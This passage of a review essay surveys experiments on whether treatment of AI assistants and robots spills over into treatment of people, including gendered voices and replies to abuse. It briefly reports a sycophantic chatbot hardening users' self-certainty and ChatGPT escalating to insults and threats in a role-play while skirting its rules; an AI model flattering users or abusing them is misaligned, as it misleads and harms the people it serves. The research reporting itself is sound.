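The anger group's results are also a problem for a simple carry-over account. Swearing at a café robot is more like venting anger at ChatGPT than telling it to be ashamed, yet the researchers report no reliable effect of anger on the emails.

Praise may also have worked indirectly. ChatGPT improved its answers more for people who praised it than for those who stayed neutral (3.70 against 2.84 out of 5, according to four human raters). The better help may have put them in a better mood when they wrote to Jamie, in which case the effect came from the quality of the help rather than their own kindness.

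The blame group may have stayed in the role that the researchers gave them, since they had spent several minutes telling an AI assistant off for poor work and then had to answer an employee who had also done poor work. A group told to blame a human assistant would have shown whether it mattered that the target was an AI.

### When the AI behaves badly

The AI's conduct could carry over as well as the customer's. Guingrich and Graziano point out that people can also learn from how the AI behaves, and several experiments have tested this.

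Harrell and Traeger varied the first partner's strategy as well as its label. Some partners always cooperated, some never did, some chose at random, and some played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. People whose first partner had played tit for tat cooperated more with the new human partner than people whose first partner had chosen at random, with odds ratios of 3.11 in the first experiment and 1.93 in the second. Partners who always cooperated had a similar but smaller effect.

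A partner who never cooperated had a delayed effect. People who had played with one began the second game about as cooperatively as those whose partner had played at random, but then cooperated less and less. In the second experiment, they were clearly less cooperative by the fourth round. By then, the benefit of a tit-for-tat partner had nearly worn off, and it was gone by the fifth round.

These effects were about as strong when people believed their first partner was a robot as when they believed it was a person. Good behaviour therefore spreads from a machine about as well as bad behaviour does. But people who had met a cooperative robot cooperated less than people who had met an equally cooperative partner they believed was human.

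Unfair treatment by an AI seems to affect whether people punish unfairness by others. In the experiments in *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024), participants first received an unfair share of money or work, which they believed either an AI or a person had decided. In a second game, they could give up some of their reward to punish a different player, a human who had acted selfishly.

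| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after its release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3, with an unfair split of time instead of money | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The percentages are much higher after the first experiment because the researchers changed the choice so that punishing the selfish player also rewarded a fair one, which many more people were willing to pay for. The gap between the two columns is similar before and after ChatGPT became available, so it probably doesn't depend on how familiar people are with chatbots.

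Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed the AI less than they blamed a human for the same unfairness, and argue that this weakens the desire to see injustice punished, including when the next wrongdoer is a person. Alternatively, being cheated by a human may make people angrier and more eager to punish the next cheat, while an unfair AI has no such effect. Harrell and Traeger point out that the experiments did not include a neutral or generous AI for comparison, which would help distinguish these explanations.

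Paying to punish a selfish stranger is a mild form of intervening. If the result holds outside the laboratory, people whom a machine has just treated badly may be slower to confront someone who mistreats a third party. This harm would differ from rudeness because they would do nothing unkind themselves.

An overly agreeable AI may also cause problems between people. In experiments reviewed by Gu and colleagues, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and more confident that they were right. The participants had not been rude to the chatbot, so this change, too, came from the chatbot's replies.

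People also pick up an AI's words. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 97 people use ChatGPT to answer customers' complaints. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to write warmly for half of the participants and formally for the others. The warm version used "sorry" with 35 participants and the formal version with three. Afterwards, an experimenter interviewed each participant for about five minutes without knowing which version they had used.

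The interviewees' remarks contained an average of 3.00 words that their own ChatGPT had used. Some overlap is inevitable when people talk about the same complaints, so the researchers also counted the words each remark shared with what the other version of ChatGPT had said to somebody else, which averaged 2.79. The difference is reliable but tiny, at about one extra word in every five remarks.

The result gives some support to the hopeful suggestion that a courteous assistant could pass on courteous language, although repeating an AI's words is not the same as adopting its manners. It also suggests that one source of carry-over does not depend on giving the AI orders.

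### Machines that seem to have feelings

Researchers disagree about whether a more humanlike AI would make carry-over stronger or weaker. Burton and Gaskin expected carry-over to be stronger with a robot that appears to have emotions. Harrell and Traeger, who represented their robot with only a picture, think a humanlike one might arouse more empathy and so damage later cooperation less.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found evidence that exposure to robots can harm attitudes towards people. In their first study, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing to music or leaping over obstacles. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it. They were also more supportive of harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms, scoring 3.04 out of 7 against 2.64 for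 the other group.

Kim and McGill explain this through assimilation, in which thinking about one example pulls people's judgement of a whole category towards it. A robot with apparent feelings seems human enough to count as an example of a human, but people still think it has far less of a mind, so their idea of humans shifts slightly towards machines. In a later study, the researchers asked 280 people to place AI and a typical person on a scale from 0 (a mindless object) to 100 (a fully developed human). After reading that AI was becoming emotionally skilled, people put AI at 41 and a person at 78. After reading that AI could not really understand emotions, they put AI at 27 and a person at 83.

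If this explanation is right, an obviously inhuman machine should have the opposite effect. People rate themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with a retired racing driver, but less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan, who is too athletic to seem like them. Kim and McGill showed 451 people the same robot videos and told half of them that Atlas could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Participants then rated statements about people in general, such as that they are cold and mechanical, with higher scores meaning a more dehumanised view.

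| What participants read about the robot | Dancing robot | Robot leaping over obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities similar to a human's | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Superhuman vision as well | 2.83 | 3.16 |

As the explanation predicts, a robot's dancing lowered people's view of humanity when the robot seemed roughly human in its abilities, but raised it when the robot could see X-rays. This also counts against the idea that people think less of humans because machines make them feel inferior, since the robot with superhuman vision was more impressive.

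Two later studies found the effect in choices with real consequences. In one, all participants read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose which gift card they would like if they won a prize draw. Of those who had read about emotionally skilled AI, 65% chose Amazon over Costco, compared with 52% of those who had read about AI's limits. In the other study, 37% of people who had read about an emotionally sensitive customer-service assistant gave up a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of human staff, compared with 50% of those who had read about a plainer assistant.

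In the gift-card study, it is again unclear which group changed. The article about AI's limits said that machines lack "intrinsic human empathy", and this reminder of what is special about people could have made readers more considerate of warehouse workers. Another of the studies is more helpful because it compared an AI therapist and a diagnostic AI with a simple program that summarises survey answers. The AI therapist led to a more dehumanised view of people than the other two, which did not differ from each other.

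These results complicate Guingrich and Graziano's suggestion that a humanlike AI could do good by encouraging considerate behaviour. Kim and McGill's participants only watched or read, so they treated the robot neither kindly nor cruelly. If seeing feelings in a machine is enough to lower people's view of humans, users' good manners may not prevent it. The people in the queue would also be as exposed as the customer, because they can see the robot just as well.

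The results fit better with Gu and colleagues' advice to make machines sound and look less human. Riedl and colleagues found something similar in an experiment where 20 small teams solved a puzzle over video calls while a voice assistant gave them pre-recorded hints. After the assistant used a particular name for an object, teams used that name more often, by about 14 percentage points when the voice sounded human but only about 3 when it sounded robotic. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few teams.

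### Minutes or months

All these experiments measured carry-over within minutes, whereas Kant worried about lasting damage to character, and norm leakage is a theory about habits that build up over months. A short-lived effect might be only a mood, or a way of thinking that has not yet worn off. Tey and colleagues suggest that a "cool down" period between using an AI and judging a person's work might be enough to deal with it. Even a brief effect could matter for a manager who uses a chatbot all morning and writes appraisals in the afternoon.

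There is little evidence over longer periods. Gu and colleagues cite a four-week study in which people who used a chatbot more also reported socialising less with others, but it had no group that went without AI, so the link may simply reflect lonely people talking to chatbots more. In their review, Lima and Morisseau consider it unclear whether conduct towards assistants affects real-life dealings at all. The experiments provide reasonable evidence that meeting an AI instead of a person can change how someone treats the next person. Lima and Morisseau's assessment is fair for insults in particular, because only Bernays and colleagues told people to be unpleasant to an AI, and their result has more than one explanation.

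### From people who act to people who watch

Almost all the participants in this research used an AI, played against one or received something from one. Kim and McGill's participants watched videos of a robot, but nobody in the videos mistreated it. None of these experiments tested anyone in the position of the six people in the queue, who watch somebody insult a robot and then have to deal with a waiter or each other.

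Research on rudeness between humans gives some reason to expect that watching someone be rude to an AI makes people ruder to each other. Foulk and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who watched one person being rude to another became ruder themselves. If hearing hostile words is enough to cause this, it should not matter much whether the target is a person or a robot. But if people become ruder because they have seen someone treat a person with contempt and get away with it, watchers who regard the robot as a machine should be largely unaffected.

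Evidence from users cannot settle how watching affects people, because some explanations for carry-over do not apply to watchers. When a customer gives a robot orders, the people in the queue give none, so norm leakage does not apply to them, and the robot has not treated them unfairly. They do hear how it talks and see how humanlike it is. Unlike the customer, they also see someone else's example. The effect on watchers could therefore be weaker or stronger than the effect on users, and an effect size from one group should not be used to estimate the other.

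*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* reports five studies of people's dealings with bots that put participants in a position closer to a bystander's. Some used a game in which a third party can punish a player who fails to share. Participants treated other people differently depending on whether those people had dealt with bots or with humans. People who followed the norms of sharing and punishing gained trust, and the gain was linked to how widely participants thought others agreed with the norm. Making that agreement clear could increase the trust people earned for following the norm when bots were involved. The studies provide evidence about how people judge and treat someone they have observed, but not about carry-over, which would mean also treating uninvolved people differently.

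An experiment on bystanders could combine a staged incident with the email that Bernays and colleagues used:

1. A participant waits near a help desk, where a confederate asks a talking assistant for directions. The assistant always makes the same mistake and gives the same replies.
2. Chance decides whether the confederate corrects the assistant neutrally or insults it.
3. Other participants see the confederate correct or insult a human clerk who makes the same mistake, or hear the same insults aimed at a jammed printer. One more group sees no incident.
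4. In another room, a different researcher asks the participant to answer an email from a stranger who has made an error. Raters who do not know what the participant saw score the reply for hostility.
5. Participants then estimate how most people talk to assistants and to clerks, and how many people would approve of insulting each.

The neutral groups and the group that sees nothing are there to avoid the ambiguity in the experiments with users, where it was often impossible to tell which group had changed. The estimates at the end would show whether a descriptive or an injunctive norm had shifted, and whether the shift was confined to machines. The emails could come out in several ways:

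| Result, compared with neutral corrections | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only insults to the clerk lead to more hostile emails | Watchers keep people and machines apart |
| Insults to the clerk and to the assistant do, but insults to the printer do not | Watchers apply what they see done to a talking machine to people |
| Insults to all three do | Hostile language spreads whatever its target |
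| Insults to the assistant lead to kinder emails | Watchers react against the rude person |

The last result would match Cialdini and colleagues' explanation of the lone litterer in the clean garage.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one on Taylor's ratings, it would need about 270 people in each group. If watching had half the effect of doing, it would need nearly 1,100 in each. Tan and colleagues staged their robot abuse for 48 people in all. Researchers could reach the larger numbers by showing people a video of the incident online, though this would be less realistic.

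## How assistants answer insults, and whether a female voice matters

For years, a user who called Apple's voice assistant Siri a bitch could hear its female voice reply, "I'd blush if I could." UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, used the reply as the title of a 2019 report on women and digital skills. One part of the report warned that assistants that sound like young women spread harmful ideas about real ones. In UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, UNESCO's director of gender equality, Saniye Gülser Corat, says that their "hardwired subservience influences how people speak to female voices". The argument can be set out as a causal chain:

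1. Companies give assistants female voices and names by default.
2. The assistants obey every request and respond meekly or playfully to sexual harassment.
3. Users, and people within earshot, come to expect women to be compliant and to put up with abuse.
4. They treat women accordingly.

Unlike norm leakage, this argument applies to bystanders. If the café robot has a woman's voice and answers an insult with a joke, everyone in the queue hears a "woman" put up with it. According to the New Statesman (2021), the report said assistants "model acceptance and tolerance of sexual harassment and verbal abuse".

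There is a good deal of evidence about how assistants reply to insults, some about how observers react, and much less about how people treat women afterwards.

### How the early assistants replied

Journalists were the first to test how assistants reply to insults. Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (2017) describes how Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Home responded to sexual remarks. The assistants mostly evaded the remarks, sometimes answered graciously or flirtatiously, and rarely told the user to stop. Google Home mostly failed to understand the remarks.

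In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) repeated the exercise more systematically. They had collected 360,000 conversations between American customers and a chatbot they built for a university competition, and about 4% of these contained sexually explicit remarks. They condensed the remarks into 35 prompts and tried them on the four commercial assistants. For comparison, they used the same prompts on older chatbots that follow written rules, chatbots that learn from data, and adult chatbots built for sexual conversation. Two coders sorted the 689 replies into categories such as joking, flirting, refusing politely and telling the user off.

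| What the user said | Usual replies from the commercial assistants |
|---|---|
| Questions about gender and sexuality, such as "Are you gay?" | Answered directly, dodged the question or said they didn't know |
| Sexualised comments | Said they didn't know or understand, or offered search results |
| Sexualised insults | Gave no answer or said they didn't understand |
| Sexual demands | Offered search results or said they didn't know, with some polite refusals |

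Siri was an exception, most often rebuking users who insulted it or asked about its sexuality. Adult chatbots did most of the flirting, and chatbots that learn from data did some.

UNESCO's description of assistants as obliging is therefore only partly accurate. The commercial assistants were mostly unresponsive, and a search engine that fails to recognize an insult isn't being submissive. But the difference may not matter much to a listener, who hears no objection either way.

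*I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a summary by EQUALS, the coalition that worked on the report with UNESCO, states that Siri's submissiveness when abused had not changed since 2011. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 audit, perhaps partly because of how the audit's coders defined telling someone off. One of their examples is "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings", a reply to a question about porn that many listeners would take as banter. Both coders were Western women of similar age, and their agreement was good but not excellent (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect).

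The audit also didn't test whether a male version of the same assistant would have replied differently. Among the adult chatbots, those with male personas produced most of the insults aimed back at users, which suggests their makers had different ideas of how men and women respond. But different people wrote those chatbots, so gender was not the only difference between them.

UNESCO attributes the assistants' manner to the lack of women among their developers, estimating that women make up 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers. But a chatbot can sound flirtatious even if nobody wrote flirtatious lines for it. Cercas Curry and Rieser trained one on Reddit conversations after filtering out profanity. When a user told it "I love watching porn", it replied, "Please tell me more about that!" Removing offensive language from the training data doesn't prevent such replies, because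 harmless words can be offensive in context.

Abuse of assistants appears to be unusually sexual. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser analysed real users' abuse of three systems and found more sexual aggression towards the systems' personas than in other collections of abusive language. Estimates of how common abuse is vary widely. Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* conservatively puts sexually explicit comments at 5% of interactions, while less than 1% of the Claude conversations described earlier were rude in any way. The Claude users mostly wanted help with a task, whereas a chatbot built for open-ended conversation invites people to test what it will say.

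### Which replies people prefer

To find out how an assistant should reply, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, collected 2,441 replies to 109 prompts. They had 472 people rate online how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Much like bystanders, the raters judged a machine's answer to a remark someone else had made.

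| Type of reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 |
| No answer | 0.445 |
| Joke that doesn't encourage the user | 0.429 |
| Saying it doesn't know | 0.429 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 |
| Flirting | 0.344 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 |

People liked polite refusal best, by roughly 0.7 standard deviations over insulting the user back but only about 0.3 over telling the user off. The commercial assistants rarely responded this way. Cortana refused politely 17% of the time and Alexa 2%.

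To weed out careless or malicious raters, Cercas Curry and Rieser excluded people who gave high ratings to most of the adult chatbots' replies. Those chatbots mainly flirted, so this also removed some people who didn't mind flirting, which makes flirting look worse than it otherwise might. The exclusion is less likely to have affected the finding that raters preferred polite refusal to silence or a telling-off.

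Raters' preferences also depended on the situation. After a sexual demand, they slightly preferred an evasive answer to a polite refusal. After a sexualised insult, telling the user off ranked third. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes an average of 0.308, well below any younger group, while those under 25 were the least happy with evasion. Men's and women's ratings did not differ reliably, but only 60 of the 190 people compared were women.

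A reply that onlookers consider appropriate may still fail to stop the abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite one study in which reproaching people reduced hate speech on Twitter, and another in which reproaches from an animated teaching agent did not stop users from abusing it.

### What has changed since 2018

Dezeen reports that Apple rewrote Siri's reply after the journalists' 2017 investigation. By April 2019, according to EQUALS, Siri answered the insult with "I don't know how to respond to that". By November 2020, one of its two answers to "you're stupid" was "I won't respond to that", which at least makes clear that Siri has recognized the insult and is declining to answer. In 2021 Apple also stopped giving new English-speaking users a female voice by default and asked them to choose a voice. Features that reward children for saying "please" address manners in general, not harassment.

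Chatbots based on language models have no fixed list of replies, so researchers have to provoke them repeatedly to see what they tend to do. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, tested eight models in July 2026. Each conversation began with an ordinary request, such as help with code, and went on for five messages in which the user became frustrated, then insulting, then persistently abusive. Each model went through 48 of these conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. Three other language models then labelled the replies. These are the results for the fifth and most abusive message:

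| Model | Ended the exchange with no way to resume | Stepped back but left a way to resume | Did some of the work | Objected to the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 15% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 17% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 79% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 25% | 23% |
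| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 92% | 75% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 33% | 38% |

Across all eight models, almost half of the final replies objected to how the user was speaking. Most of these systems no longer match the older description of assistants that ignore abuse or don't understand it, though the comparison is loose because Guey and colleagues used general insults, not sexual ones. None of the models ended the conversation in the first three messages, so a bystander who overheard a single insult would probably not hear one do so.

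The labels for stepping back are less certain than those for ending the exchange, because human coders agreed with them less often.

The columns also show that firm replies can differ greatly. Gemini often closed the exchange with a line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here" and never mentioned the abuse. Grok usually kept working but also objected. A listener would learn from Grok's objection that the insults were out of line, which is an injunctive norm, but would get no reason for Gemini's withdrawal. An objection from the target may also have limited influence, since rebukes in Chen and colleagues' experiments had more influence when they came from a third party.

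In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation in its consumer apps. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* quotes the company as reserving this for "rare, extreme cases" of persistent harm or abuse, such as a user asking for sexual content involving minors. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes the feature as a last resort after several refusals. The Decoder's reporter tried to trigger it and failed.

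Anthropic's stated reason is a precaution for the model's own sake, not concern for women or bystanders. Parisi (2025) reports in *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being* that the company wants "low-cost interventions to mitigate risks to model welfare", though it isn't sure such welfare is possible. UNESCO wanted assistants to discourage abuse for the sake of people, whether or not the machine feels anything. The two reasons could lead to different designs. A chatbot can protect itself, if there is anything to protect, by quietly ending the chat, but a voice assistant meant to influence a family has to object out loud.

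The results from Guey and colleagues neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's account. Guey and colleagues looked only at text that newer models produced through a programming interface, where neither Claude model ever announced an unconditional end to the conversation.

A chatbot can also return insults. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* describes a study in which Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper had ChatGPT 4.0 respond, turn by turn, to what people said in five filmed arguments over parking spaces. ChatGPT began with sarcasm, which let it be rude without openly breaking its rules, and moved on to insults, swearing and threats. In several cases it was ruder than the person in the original argument.

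ChatGPT may have turned hostile because it had a full description of the dispute and the people in it, and an angry driver is a fairly easy part to continue. This explanation is simpler than the university's claim that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". The situation also differs from asking for help with an email and then calling the assistant stupid. Still, the study shows that a long, hostile conversation can outweigh a model's training to be polite, which matters for any company that wants its robot to play a character. Onlookers would probably dislike the result, judging by the 2019 ratings and the café role-play in Sweden.

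### Hearing a female robot talk back

UNESCO's next claim is that people learn something about women from these exchanges. In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021) tested a hopeful version of this claim, that a robot can weaken stereotypes by standing up to sexism. They showed videos to 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a school in Sweden. In the videos, Sara, a robot head with a woman's face and voice, invites two young people to study robotics and says it would especially like to work with girls because "the future is too important to be left to men". One of them, a young man, insults the robot and, in the version for older pupils, adds that girls belong in the kitchen.

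Sexist insults like this one are not confined to scripts, and a robot in a church has received one from a visitor. Sara answered in one of three ways:

- It said, "I won't respond to that", which was Siri's line at the time.
- It gave a reason, saying that teams with both men and women build better robots.
- It hit back by calling him an idiot, or stupid in the version for younger pupils, and saying that it wouldn't want to work with him.

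Girls found Sara most credible when it gave a reason and least credible when it used Siri's line. This order held for their separate ratings of its expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill. Which reply Sara gave made no reliable difference to boys' ratings.

Before and after the video, pupils also rated how far they agreed that girls find computer science harder than boys do. Among boys who heard Sara give a reason, average agreement fell from 1.66 to 1.41 on a scale from 0 to 4 (p = 0.023). Winkle and colleagues present this as a sign that robots could reduce gender bias, but the evidence is weak for two reasons. They compared answers before and after within each group but did not report whether these boys changed more than boys who heard Siri's line. They also tested two statements about gender in six groups, for a total of twelve comparisons. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were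 independent, there would be about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one p-value below 0.05.

After the counterattack, girls agreed more strongly that it was important to encourage girls to study computer science (2.89, up from 2.57), but they were less interested in learning about robotics themselves (2.00, down from 2.42). Winkle and colleagues wonder whether the girls saw Sara as a teacher attacking a pupil and imagined being attacked next.

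Winkle, Jackson and colleagues, in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, repeated the experiment with 225 adults from universities in Sweden, the United States and Japan. The robot was again more credible when it gave a reason than when it declined to respond, this time among men too. The Bayes factor was 7.9, meaning the data were about eight times as likely if the two replies differed in credibility as if they did not. Views about girls and computer science did not change meaningfully in any country. Winkle and colleagues suggest that children may change their minds more readily than adults, but the small change among the Swedish boys may instead have been due to chance.

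The adults also chose how Sara should respond in general. A sympathetic response here is one that sympathizes with the person who insulted the robot, for example by telling him the robot understands why he might feel that way.

| Preferred response | Sweden | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy without an apology | 55% of men, 70% of women | 63% of men, 82% of women | 43% of men, 57% of women |
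| Sympathy with an apology | 10% of men, no women | 8% of men, no women | 29% of men, 24% of women |

The list of options did not include giving a reason, so people could not choose the reply that had done best for credibility. The lack of support for an apology among Swedish and American women still matters, because an apology may work best on the abuser. Winkle and colleagues cite experiments in South Korea by Hyojin Chin and others, in which sympathetic agents, nearly all of them apologetic, seemed to make abusive users feel the most guilt. A company might therefore have to choose between a reply that shames the customer and one that avoids letting other customers in the queue hear a female voice apologise for being insulted. The evidence on guilt is uncertain, however. In an earlier experiment by Chin and a colleague, as Cercas Curry and Rieser point out, participants abused the agent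 because the researchers told them to, and people following instructions have less to feel guilty about.

Neither experiment shows that meek assistants do harm. Even the mildest reply was a refusal, and no group heard Sara flirt or say that it would blush. Sara was also female in every version, so it is unclear whether a male robot would have gained as much credibility by giving a reason. The question about computer science concerns girls' ability, whereas UNESCO worried that people would expect women to be submissive.

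### Female victims and female partners

Two other experiments did vary the machine's gender. In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues showed 417 people, mostly students at a university in Texas, one of four silent 11-second videos. In each, a man pushes a victim against a table, covers their head with a plastic bag and then pulls a rope around their neck, much as in the videos of the toy dinosaur. The victim was a woman, a man, or a small Nao robot presented as either "Alejandra" or "Alejandro". Their later paper (2023) has the same design and number of participants, so the two papers almost certainly describe a single experiment.

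| Viewers' reaction | Human victim compared with robot | Female victim compared with male |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at the video | d = 0.23 higher | d = 0.49 higher |
| Sympathy for the victim | d = 0.48 higher | d = 0.33 higher |
| Seeing the victim as frightened or in pain | d = 0.34 higher | No reliable difference |

Viewers were more distressed when the victim was presented as female, and this mattered more than whether the victim was a human or a robot. The effect of gender was about as large for robots as for people. Viewers did not think female victims suffered more, so their extra distress probably came from seeing a man attack a woman, or a robot presented as one. The attacker was male in every video, so it is impossible to tell whether a female attacker would have provoked the same reaction.

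This result doesn't fit a simple version of UNESCO's argument. If assistants had taught people that women put up with abuse, one might expect people to mind less when the victim is female, but they minded more. The comparison doesn't settle much, though, because most people know that strangling a woman is wrong but might still not mind a lewd remark to Alexa. The distress could also come from traditional ideas about women. People who scored higher on "benevolent sexism", the patronising belief that women need men's protection, tended to be more upset and more sympathetic, although all the correlations were below 0.2.

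Men found the videos funnier when the victim was a robot than when it was a person (d = 0.39), but women and non-binary participants did not. On average, participants said the videos were not amusing. Still, if men in a café queue are more likely to laugh when someone abuses a robot, the women there may conclude that the men approve.

A female label seems to offer AI less protection in a game played for money. In *AI's assigned gender affects human AI cooperation* (2025), Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri had 402 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners described as either AI or human, and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. Exploiting a partner in this game means refusing to cooperate while expecting the partner to cooperate, and distrusting one means refusing for fear that the partner will refuse too. Participants tended to exploit AI partners labelled female, and to distrust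 those labelled male, more than they did human partners with the same label.

People seem willing to take advantage of a machine because it is labelled female, even when it has no voice and gives no submissive replies. This fits the stereotype of women as accommodating.

Refusals seem to follow a similar pattern. According to Winkle and colleagues, people in Jackson, Williams and Smith's 2020 experiment, *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, considered it more acceptable for male robots to reject commands than for female ones. Customers may therefore take offence more easily when a café's robot objects to their language in a woman's voice.

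In all of these experiments, people apply their ideas about men and women to the machine. UNESCO's argument also depends on machines influencing people's ideas about women. One of the researchers behind the money game, quoted in LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, warns that humanlike features risk "transferring and reinforcing" existing biases. The game provides evidence that people transfer their biases to AI, but showing that AI reinforces those biases would require measuring how participants treated women before and after they played with it.

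### From the machine to real women

None of the experiments described here measured how participants treated women afterwards. Burton and Gaskin's survey found no link between politeness to assistants and politeness to people, but it included no questions about women in particular. The 2018 audit *#MeToo* cites research on violent games to support the idea that behavior toward assistants carries over to people, but the effects in that field are small and disputed, as discussed earlier.

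The claim is plausible, and more likely to hold for bystanders than for lone users, given Lima and Morisseau's point about audiences. An assistant that laughs off a sexist insult leaves it unchallenged in front of everyone in the room. But listeners would learn mainly from the person who spoke and the people who stayed silent. The assistant's female voice may only make the insult sound as if it applies to women.

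To test UNESCO's argument, researchers would need to vary the assistant's gender and its replies separately. Suppose that people overhear someone insult an assistant with a female or a male voice, which either jokes along or objects, and then work with a woman they have never met. UNESCO's argument predicts that joking along leads people to treat her worse, and that it does so more when the voice is female. In symbols, with *T* standing for how well people treat her on average, the prediction is:

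(*T*female, objects − *T*female, jokes) − (*T*male, objects − *T*male, jokes) > 0

If the two differences were equal and above zero, meek replies would be harmful whatever the voice, a result closer to norm leakage. If both were zero but people treated the woman worse after hearing a female voice, the voice alone would be the problem. The experiment should also give half of the participants a male work partner, to show whether any harm is specific to women.

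Testing whether one difference is larger than another takes a large sample. Detecting a gap of 0.24 standard deviations between the two differences, the size of the effect on Taylor's caption in the experiments by Tey and colleagues, would take about 545 people in each of the four groups, twice as many per group as a simple comparison. Adding the male work partner would double the total.

A single session would also miss the effect UNESCO described, which comes from years of hearing female voices take orders. Winkle and colleagues say that genuine changes in attitude would probably require longer studies with many interactions. A study could give households an assistant with a randomly chosen voice and compare how family members speak to and about women at the start and end of a year. Studying families who chose the assistant's voice themselves would be a poor substitute, because people who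 pick a female voice may already hold different views.

### Choosing a voice

UNESCO made its recommendations without such evidence. According to SC Magazine's *UNESCO releases set of recommendations designed to promote gender equality*, it advises ending the practice of making assistants female by default, looking into a neutral "machine gender", and programming assistants to discourage sexist insults. The usual commercial objection to the first two is that customers like female voices. The research that Winkle and colleagues review offers some support for this. Participants in Japan preferred a female robot to a male one as a guide, for example, and several studies link giving a robot a gender with more positive attitudes towards it. Results on which gender suits which job are mixed outside Japan.

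A preference for female voices only weakly answers UNESCO's criticism, though. If people like to hear a woman's voice from a guide or an assistant because they associate women with helping, the preference is an effect of the stereotype. A company can use it to predict what will sell, but not to judge whether the product does harm.

The more serious problem is that people may not hear a neutral voice as neutral. Bazazi and colleagues note that users often assign a gender to systems such as ChatGPT even when nothing in the design suggests one. Winkle and colleagues make the same point about robots with few gender cues, and add that an ambiguous humanoid can seem more uncanny. A neutral voice could still help if users were evenly split between hearing it as male and hearing it as female, since listeners would not always hear a woman taking orders. It would help much less if most people imagined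 the same gender. The gender they imagine might well depend on the voice's job, such as giving legal advice or taking a coffee order.

Winkle and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to UNESCO's and deliberately gave Sara a female face and voice. They reason that if people will see robots as male or female anyway, a female robot that argues back could make it seem more normal for women to do the same. They cite Clifford Nass and colleagues, who suggested that machines that defy gender expectations might change deeply ingrained biases in the long run. The replication offers little support for this idea so far, since adults' views did not change after one video.

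The wording of a reply is easier to change than how people hear a voice. In both of Winkle and colleagues' experiments, giving a reason made the robot more credible to at least some viewers and did not make it less credible to any group they compared. The café could therefore have its robot object to a sexist remark, in whatever voice it has, with little risk of losing the respect of the people in the queue. The videos don't show how the customer who made the remark would react, because the man who insulted Sara was an actor.

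## Children who watch and parents who judge

Burton and Gaskin expected assistants to affect children more than the young adults they surveyed, because children are still learning how to speak to people such as waiters, while most adults settled this long ago.

Children learn manners both from parents who prompt them to say "please" and "thank you" and from set phrases they pick up in conversation, according to the research reviewed in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021). A smart speaker can bring these two influences into conflict. A father who reminds his daughter to say "please" to her grandmother may tell the speaker to stop or skip a song several times before breakfast, and his daughter hears that a bare command works. Levy warned about children imitating parents who scream at robots, but a child could imitate this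 milder behaviour too.

The same review gives a reason to doubt that children will carry curtness toward machines over to people. Children as young as two speak differently to an unfamiliar adult than to a parent, and very young bilingual children switch to their listener's language. Children also understand early that robots and computers are a different kind of thing from people. The daughter might therefore learn that people are curt with smart speakers and still say "please" to her grandmother. Being young makes her more likely to adopt a norm about machines, but she won't necessarily apply it to people.

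### Children around a robot in a shopping mall

The best evidence on children who see others mistreat a robot comes from Japan. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes children in a shopping mall who repeatedly blocked a patrolling robot's path, called it names such as "you idiot", and sometimes kicked or punched it.

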